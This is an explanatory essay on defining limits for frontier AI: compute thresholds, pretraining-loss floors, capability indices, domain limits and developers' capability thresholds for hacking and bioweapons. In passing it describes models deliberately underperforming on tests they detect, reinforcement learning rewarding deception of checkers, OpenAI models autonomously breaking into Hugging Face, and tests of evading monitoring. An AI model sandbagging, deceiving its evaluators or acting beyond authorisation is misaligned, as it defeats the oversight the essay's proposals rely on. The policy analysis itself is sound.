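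He distinguishes several ways such an agreement could fail. Monitors may not detect a secret cluster. If a state splits one run between several companies or countries, monitors may see all the pieces and still have to work out that they belong together. Better algorithms are a harder problem than either, because a country can obey the agreement completely and still build the kind of model the threshold was supposed to reveal.

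Someone would then have to decide when progress has made the agreed number obsolete, and Daley expects that decision to be political. Some people will raise real defects, while opponents of the agreement will present every imaginable evasion as proof that it can't be verified. He recommends that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before governments commit to positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. At a threefold improvement each year, a compute threshold fixed at the start of even a four-year negotiation would be 81 times weaker by the end.

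More ambitious agreements depend even more heavily on how much computing power a frontier model needs. The LessWrong discussion of McCandlish's post concerns one proposal, Plan A, which would make advances in algorithms public, on the reasoning that this would be safe as long as monitors watched every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP, far more clusters are big enough, and backslashN worries that unmonitored ones may already be dangerous. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

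Nesov is less alarmed, because the concern is how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. Suppose that building Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods discovered since then are three times as efficient. Building its equal would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and its successor would take more. Such a run remains a large industrial project that monitors have a decent chance of finding. But another threefold improvement would reduce the computing needed to match Fable 5 to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than Meta used for an open model in 2024.

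## Defining the target by overall capability or by generality itself

A compute threshold weakens as algorithms improve, because it limits the computation that goes into a model rather than the capability that results. Two other proposals would restrict capability directly, and both are based on the premise that modern AI is general. One would cap the overall capability of any system, whatever people use it for. The other would allow a system to become extremely capable as long as it stays within one domain, such as medicine.

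The cap became much more concrete on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published private measurements of its models and suggested using them to set industry-wide limits. Anthropic replied with its own measurements twelve days later.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

A cap on overall capability requires a number that tracks it. OpenAI's candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage.

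The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If a passage has n tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then the loss is

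L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and the perplexity is eᴸ. "Log-perplexity" is therefore another name for the loss. Here is the calculation for a passage of three tokens:

1. The model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8.
2. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, which add up to about 2.303.
3. Dividing by three gives a loss of 0.768.
4. The perplexity is e^0.768, or about 2.15, so the model was on average about as unsure as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

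A lower loss indicates a more capable model, so a rule could cap capability by setting a minimum loss. For instance, it might prohibit training any model to a loss below 0.7.

The usual argument for treating next-token prediction as a measure of intelligence is based on compression. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the negative base-2 logarithm of a token's probability is the minimum number of bits needed to store that token for anyone who has the same model. A better predictor can therefore store the same text in less space. A model with a loss of 0.99 could store a million tokens in about 179 kilobytes, and one with a loss of 0.76 would need about 137. To save that space, the model has to learn whatever regularities the text contains, which in computer code include what the program is meant to do.

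### Pachocki's common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) makes a strong version of this argument. He writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to base shared safety standards on that measure.

OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and the current test uses internal code that the company keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more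 "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7 but admits that he doesn't know what they will be.

That admission is a large part of Pachocki's case for a limit. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes his proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches some concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the working that a model writes out before it answers.

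A floor on loss would fix the main defect of compute thresholds. If a developer finds a method that gets the same performance from a tenth of the computing, training compute falls but the model's loss stays the same, so the floor still applies. This is true whether people or AI systems discovered the method. Developers can forecast the loss before they finish a large training run, so they would have some warning before crossing the floor.

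But knowing a model's loss doesn't tell anyone what it will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Whoever set the first floor on loss would not know which abilities it would hold back. Pachocki could fairly reply that this is why the limit should be set before the next abilities appear.

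#### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman turned this into company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman propose that these be "evolving limits", and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable.

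They back perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity is a poor way to compare AI with people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that human volunteers did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. If the limit were human performance at predicting text, developers would have crossed it years ago with models that could barely do arithmetic. Any limit set "relative to people" will need a different test of human performance.

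Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, since a limit that moves only when developers meet a condition is a real limit until they meet it. But nobody has yet specified the limit or the condition.

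### How fast is the loss falling?

Developers who set successive limits need to know how quickly they are approaching the next one. The evaluation organisation METR fitted a trend to OpenAI's data, excluding the company's internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

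The difference matters for a floor because a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the newer rate, compared with 2.7 years at the older rate.

The break has several possible explanations, with different implications. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the results of two years of ordinary research arrived at once. If so, the steep fall is partly a one-off. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

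Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since widened its estimate of the speed-up to between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend. But two indices that combine models' scores on many tests show no similar break in 2026. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A model that gets better at reasoning at length can score higher on tests while its loss hardly changes.

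OpenAI's history fits that explanation. Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5.2 about 152. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the score rose by only about 7 points. A floor on loss set in 2023, just below GPT-4's level, would have permitted almost all the AI progress that most people noticed over the next three years.

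### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes much the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes OpenAI's disclosure, calls loss an excellent research tool, and publishes Anthropic's own curve. But he lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them.

#### The loss leaves out reinforcement learning

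Developers measure the loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect gains from that stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Suppose, for illustration, that developers had agreed on a floor of 0.89.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | With a floor of 0.89 |
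|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Permitted |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Permitted |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Permitted |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Prohibited |

The floor would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Any floor between 0.876 and 0.902 would have done the same. The result holds not only on Anthropic's version of the index but also on Epoch AI's public one, which gives GPT-4.5 137 and o3 147. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

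Defenders of a floor can reasonably reply that GPT-4.5 scored lower because OpenAI hadn't given it the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o3. With the same training, GPT-4.5 would probably have become the stronger of the two. The floor would then limit what later training has to work with. Kaplan's summary is consistent with this, since he treats a model's loss as a rough guide to the least it can do, not the most. But a regulator who wants to limit the most a model can do also needs a guide to that maximum.

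Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a floor on loss. Using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted an equation that predicts a model's Epoch score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under the floor. On these figures, a floor that held for two years would allow about one year of ordinary progress.

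Ivanov cautions that this result comes from open models and may not carry over to the leading closed ones. It also describes a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap they would put that money and effort into later stages, so the cap could slow progress less than the result implies. He adds that halving the rate of progress may still be worth doing, which seems right, and some supporters of a cap might want just that.

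#### Developers can move the number

The loss depends on which text a developer uses for the test and how its software divides that text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's software uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, and the negative logarithms for the whole document add up to 1,000 for both. If the first model's software splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,300, the first model's loss is 1.00 and the second's is 0.77, which makes the second look far more advanced.

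This problem is easy to fix by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. Several OpenAI staff quickly replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference wouldn't be hard. A harder problem is that each company tests its models on its own private code. Kaplan says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. A common test would need text that none of the companies had trained on, presumably held by somebody they all trusted.

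Companies normally want high scores, but a cap would also give them a reason to make their models look worse than they are. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. More realistically, a developer could train a model on less of the material in the test and teach it the rest after the test.

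The commenters disagree about how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it would surely be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming its useful abilities. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would work but considers the loss harder to game than most other plausible measures. Both could be right, since a score may be good enough for companies that want to keep an agreement but useless against one that wants to cheat.

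#### A cap might push developers the wrong way

Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Pretraining only rewards imitating text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include deceiving the checker. Two models with equal test scores could therefore differ a lot in trustworthiness, and a floor on pretraining loss would favour the less trustworthy kind.

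*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions the related problem that companies could spend the capped period finding better ways to train models, then use all of them when the limit rises. Progress would pause and then jump, which isn't obviously safer than steady progress. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing partly because they also slow down research into training methods.

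Kaplan is open to limits on capability, but he would replace the single number with three measures: a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies, which neither of OpenAI's essays mentions.

### What a capability index measures

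A capability index combines results from many tests into one number. The method comes from educational testing. Each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a, which is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Each model has a capability C. The index assumes that a model's score on a test is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, 88% when its capability is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce a large table of models' test results. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests they take overlap enough to link them.

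The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the makers of IQ tests set the average to 100. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

Critics doubt that even the gaps mean anything. Under the formula, going from 27% to 50% on a test counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two, but another curve might fit the results about as well and give different gaps. Researchers also keep writing new tests just hard enough to tell the latest models apart, so a steady rise in the index depends partly on which tests they choose to write.

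This matters less for a cap than for a claim about speed. A cap only requires ranking models correctly, and the ranking is fairly robust. Ivanov's 52% is a ratio of two rates, so it would change if the scale were stretched in some places and squeezed in others. What counts as "halving" AI progress would change for the same reason.

A cap based on an index would also be hard to enforce because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 runs from about 131 to 139. If the limit were 138, a regulator couldn't say with confidence whether GPT-4.5 had exceeded it, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would contest the decision. A model that can detect a test can also do badly on purpose, and Pachocki expects models to get better at detecting tests.

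The index covers reinforcement learning, but developers can only calculate it once a model exists. The loss is available much earlier but misses much of what happens later. A regulator could use a low loss as the signal to look closely at a model, as defenders of compute thresholds want to use compute, and then use the index to decide. But this arrangement would still have missed o3 if the signal had been a loss of 0.89.

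Even with a perfect measure of overall capability, a cap would do badly on one of the four tests, because it doesn't spare ordinary use. It would prohibit a model just above the limit even though that model might be excellent at finding tumours and no help to a terrorist. Supporters of a cap can accept this drawback if their main fear is losing control of AI, because that danger comes from ability in general and a rule against only the harmful abilities wouldn't address it.

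### Aguirre's triple intersection

The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. He would define the target differently. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he distinguishes an AI system's autonomy, its generality and its intelligence, meaning how well it does its tasks.

Aguirre objects to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, which he calls autonomous general intelligence. A program that predicts how proteins fold can be extremely intelligent while being narrow and passive. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject, but only acts when asked, is general and fairly intelligent without being very autonomous. Aguirre would permit all of these as tools, with more regulation for the riskier ones. A system that combines all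 three properties could replace people instead of helping them, and could escape their control.

This rule would prevent far fewer beneficial uses of AI than a cap would. Hospitals could use programs that read scans far better than any doctor, and a general assistant could keep improving as long as a person stayed in charge of it. Developers could also choose which property to give up.

A serious weakness is that autonomy is easy to add. A short program can prompt a chatbot for the next step, carry out the answer, report the result and prompt it again. The model hasn't changed, but the combination now pursues a goal over many steps. If the developer has published the weights, anybody can do this, and no rule about how the developer sold the model will stop them.

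All three properties are also matters of degree, and the leading models have gone quite far in each. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were general, skilled at hacking, and acting without any person's direction. Under the definition, one could argue either that they were already the kind of system Aguirre wants to prevent or that they still fell short.

Aguirre deals with this partly through liability, which would be strictest for systems that combine all three properties and lighter for developers who keep their systems weak, narrow or passive. That gives companies a reason to collect evidence of their systems' limits. His outright prohibition relies on compute limits, banning training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and systems that run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Inspectors would therefore check compute, even though the reason for the rule is the combination of three properties.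 Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the training cap looks far too high to block the systems it is meant to prohibit. Aguirre could lower it, but it would then also prohibit more of the tools he wants to keep.

### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Suleyman, who has argued for containment, made a similar proposal for his own company, Microsoft. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he said it would build very advanced systems that always serve people. These would be "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limited autonomy. He gave medical diagnosis and clean energy as areas where such systems could far surpass people.

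"Tend towards" is weaker than a prohibition, and one company's aim doesn't bind its competitors. The essay is still a useful test of whether domain limits are practical, because Microsoft already had an example. In June 2025 its researchers described a diagnostic system that solved about 85% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Experienced doctors, working without reference books or colleagues, averaged 20%.

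The system behind this apparently narrow superhuman ability used a general language model to play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. It got its best results with OpenAI's o3. The instructions and the software around the model limited the system to medicine, while other customers were using the same o3 to write code and essays.

People might therefore mean two different things by a domain-limited system. One is a model trained only on data from one field, so that it never learns anything else. The other is a general model that a company lets customers use for only one purpose. The first kind of limit survives theft, because a thief who copies the weights of a protein model gets only a protein model. The second works only while the company controls access, since a thief who copies the weights gets all of the general model's capabilities.

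Companies mostly prefer general models to specialized ones because they are cheaper and often better. A doctor, for example, needs to understand a patient's badly written letter, do some arithmetic and read a study in another language, and a general model can already do all of that.

### The protein-design result

Protein design used to be a good example of a job for specialised systems. Scientists usually use models trained for biology to design proteins that attach to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) that its general GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, said about 11% of the designs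 bound their targets.

A cap on overall capability, set as a minimum loss close to GPT-5.2's, would have blocked GPT-6.2, whose loss is much lower. That would have ruled out GPT-6.2's protein designs, programming and mathematics, along with any dangerous abilities it has. But OpenAI's score measures how well a model predicts code, so a specialised biology model that can't write code has no meaningful score. The cap would not restrict such a model even if it could design toxins, which is the opposite of what someone worried mainly about biological weapons would want.

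A domain limit does the reverse. It would permit the specialised biology models and restrict GPT-6. Its supporters can point out that scientists were already designing proteins without a general model, so medicine might lose fairly little. This is a decent argument, although a general model can help scientists who don't know how to operate the specialised ones. (It can help other people who don't know how to operate them, too.)

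The result makes limiting a general model by domain look much harder. A licence to use GPT-6 for "reasoning and programming" would also have permitted protein design, because GPT-6 designs proteins by reasoning and programming. Regulators would have to list the forbidden domains and then keep testing for new routes into them.

A narrow system can still be dangerous. The drug-discovery software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules was neither general nor autonomous, so it would count as a tool under Aguirre's definition. He would still regulate dangerous tools, but the triple intersection doesn't help identify this one, because its danger comes from the particular task it is good at.

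### Connecting narrow systems

GPT-6 worked with specialised models, which helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. The result is therefore also evidence about what happens when general and narrow systems work together.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of specialised AI services could do everything people expect from a single general AI. One service might write software, another might plan experiments, and others could develop new services to fill gaps. Drexler thought this would be safer than one general agent because each service would have a limited task and people could inspect what passed between them.

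If he is right, a rule that checks systems one at a time can approve every part of a general system. A regulator could instead judge the whole collection together, as Aguirre's definition would require. But the collection may have no developer to hold responsible, because a user might connect a planner from one company to a coding model from another and a biology model downloaded for free.

Not every combination is worrying, though. Connecting a spam filter to a translation program produces a spam filter that works in more languages. Generality appears when one component can direct the others, detect when they fail and try something else. In the protein work, GPT-6 could be that component. A narrow system probably stays narrow as long as no general system is directing it.

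This gives supporters of a domain limit a more precise target than "connected systems". They could restrict the models capable of directing others and leave specialised tools free to exchange data. But those are the general models that hundreds of millions of people already use, and some of them have open weights. A government could restrict the next generation, but it couldn't recall the copies people have already downloaded, and each new specialised tool would make those copies more useful.

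## Defining the target by specific dangerous capabilities

A cap on overall capability would prohibit a model that is excellent at finding tumours, and a limit on generality would permit narrow software that designs toxins. Leading AI developers have mostly tried to avoid both problems by targeting particular abilities that could cause enormous harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a stated level of such an ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

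### Why developers chose capability thresholds

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four kinds of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published it.

A compute threshold is easy to measure but, as the forum accepts, it can miss small dangerous models and catch large harmless ones. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size. This is the most direct approach, and aviation regulators use it when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But they have a long record of flights and crashes, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. An outcome threshold is crossed if a model would uniquely enable someone to bring about a specified intolerable result. Meta proposed this approach in February 2025.

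The forum describes capability thresholds as a compromise because they are closer to the harm than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk thresholds. They have become the most common kind of threshold in developers' safety frameworks. The forum also warns that a threshold based only on capability can miss how people will use a system after its release.

A simple formula shows how much that leaves out. Suppose people attempt a certain attack N times a year, a model raises their chance of success from p₀ to p₁, and each success kills H people. The expected number of extra deaths a year is

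N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

With 20 attempts, a rise in the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%, and 10,000 deaths per success, the expected increase is 1,000 deaths. Developers use "uplift" to mean how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the tools they already have, which here is p₁ − p₀. A capability test provides some evidence about uplift, but not about how many people will attempt the attack.

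### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A developer makes a capability threshold in five steps:

1. It chooses a harm to prevent, such as the release of a known pathogen that could kill thousands of people.
2. It works out which ability an attacker lacks. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques and the stages of the attack, and then to look for bottlenecks that AI could remove. In biology, the bottleneck may be practical laboratory skill, since many published papers already describe the methods.
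3. It picks a test to stand in for that ability, because it can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. The test might consist of questions about failed experiments, or laboratory work on a harmless virus.
4. It sets a pass mark, the result at which it will stop treating the model as safe without further protection.
5. It decides which safeguards a model needs after crossing the threshold, such as classifiers that block certain requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

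In the second and third steps, the developer replaces something it cares about with something easier to observe. It can get the last step wrong even if it does the others well. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with biology filters in May 2025 but didn't run the filters on its contractors' traffic until April 2026. The threshold had worked as Anthropic intended, but part of the protection it required was missing for eleven months.

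### The wording in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework with capability thresholds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that was current in December took effect in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI was still using these levels in August 2026. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the detailed wording for High.

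| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use them. Novel weapons: replaces the rare experts needed to develop them. | No threshold |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without people. | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. |
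| Google | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". |

All three care about what a model adds, so they need a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is sensible because, if developers compared each model with the one before it, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model adding much.

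The wording leaves a lot to judgement. "Significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" have no numbers attached, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders therefore can't check a developer's conclusion the way they could check a calculation of training compute.

The biggest difference is in hacking, which Anthropic handles separately from its policy on the most catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that hacking isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but he finds the omission odd and thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice. The omission is especially strange because Anthropic's best-known decision to hold back a model was about hacking.

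### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, and gave it only to a handpicked group of technology and security firms.

Finding a flaw in a program is different from exploiting it. A flaw might let an outsider overwrite a few bytes of memory, which is useless to an attacker who doesn't know how to use it to take control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about exploitation. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

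The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model independently and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-guarded one.

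#### Where the ability came from

Anthropic said it hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. The skills emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws.

This explanation fits how attackers exploit flaws. An attacker has to read a program closely, form a theory about how it will behave, write code to test the theory, and keep going after many failures. A good programmer does the same when looking for the cause of a crash. A model that was "not explicitly trained" to hack may still have learned about it from its training data, since ordinary programming material includes plenty about security. Outsiders can't check what the data contained.

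If Anthropic is right, a developer can't prevent a model from learning to hack by leaving out training on hacking. It can only decide what to do once a model that is better at programming turns out to be better at hacking too. Other developers who improve their models' coding should expect the same result.

#### Epoch AI's review

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examined the public evidence on finding flaws separately from the evidence on exploiting them. It found a large jump in the ability to exploit them. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

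It was unclear how much the model helped find flaws in practice. The organisations with early access reported many more flaws than before, but they had also started spending much more on looking for them, so the count reflects their budgets as well as the model.

Users had mixed experiences. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said Mythos had found one low-severity bug and another issue the project considered insignificant, and had raised several false alarms. The security company Palo Alto Networks had a false-alarm rate of about 30% with Mythos and two other models, although the rate fell as the company adapted them to its systems.

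The results for the web browser Firefox were very different. According to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Firefox's developers went from roughly 25 security fixes a month in 2025 to about 65 in February and March 2026, when they used Opus 4.6 with new software for directing the search. In April, with Mythos Preview, they made 423. 80,000 Hours concludes that the software and the model were both large factors. This seems the best explanation, and it fits the curl result, since a project that experts have already searched thoroughly may have few flaws left to find.

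GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and its launch didn't cause a catastrophe. Some people concluded that the alarm was exaggerated. 80,000 Hours replies that society has to respond to what the models can do and how fast they are improving, and for this it hardly matters which company is ahead. If anything, two companies reaching similar scores at about the same time is a reason to expect more such models.

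Epoch AI's distinction also matters for the wording of a threshold. Several earlier models would have met a threshold for finding flaws, so it would have done little to distinguish Mythos Preview. A threshold for building complete attacks would have been much closer to what worried Anthropic. Anthropic's later safeguards partly follow this distinction. According to its September 2026 system card, Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, while its classifiers still block riskier requests.

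### Known and novel biological weapons

Anthropic has formal thresholds for biology. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The one for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and members who have recent doctorates from leading universities. A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide such a team through designing, testing and spreading a new agent. The agent must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

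Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. Mowshowitz objects that the new version covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts. A model that made those experts ten times faster, for instance, might not meet the threshold.

Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It called this a precaution, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. By September 2026, it was treating several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as having reached the known-weapons threshold.

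It hasn't yet judged that a model has crossed the novel-weapons threshold. *CB Threat Models* describes tests of Mythos Preview in which no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both greatly improved by the model and realistic to carry out.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people used the model on stand-in research projects, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. In that project, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in the 16 hours available without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were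 and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic had feasibility scores and estimates of time saved but had published no threshold for either. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden advance before it happened.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, similarly accepts the conclusion but criticises the evidence. The decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its reasoning. Asking specialists is a reasonable way to judge whether a model can replace them, but a group this small is weak evidence because a different group might have led to a different decision.

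### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The known-weapons threshold depends on whether a model helps an inexperienced person at a laboratory bench, which written tests can't settle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial designed to answer this question.

Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models of the time, while the other 76 had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

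Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even that gap fell just short of statistical significance. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

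Written tests from the same period were much more alarming. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) tested models and expert virologists on difficult practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. In Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, people who had the model's help in writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet.

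A developer that had set its danger threshold at "better than an expert virologist" would have declared a model dangerous in April 2025, a few months before novices using similar models failed to show a clear benefit in the laboratory. Even if a model can answer a question about contaminated cells, a beginner may not notice the contamination or know which question to ask.

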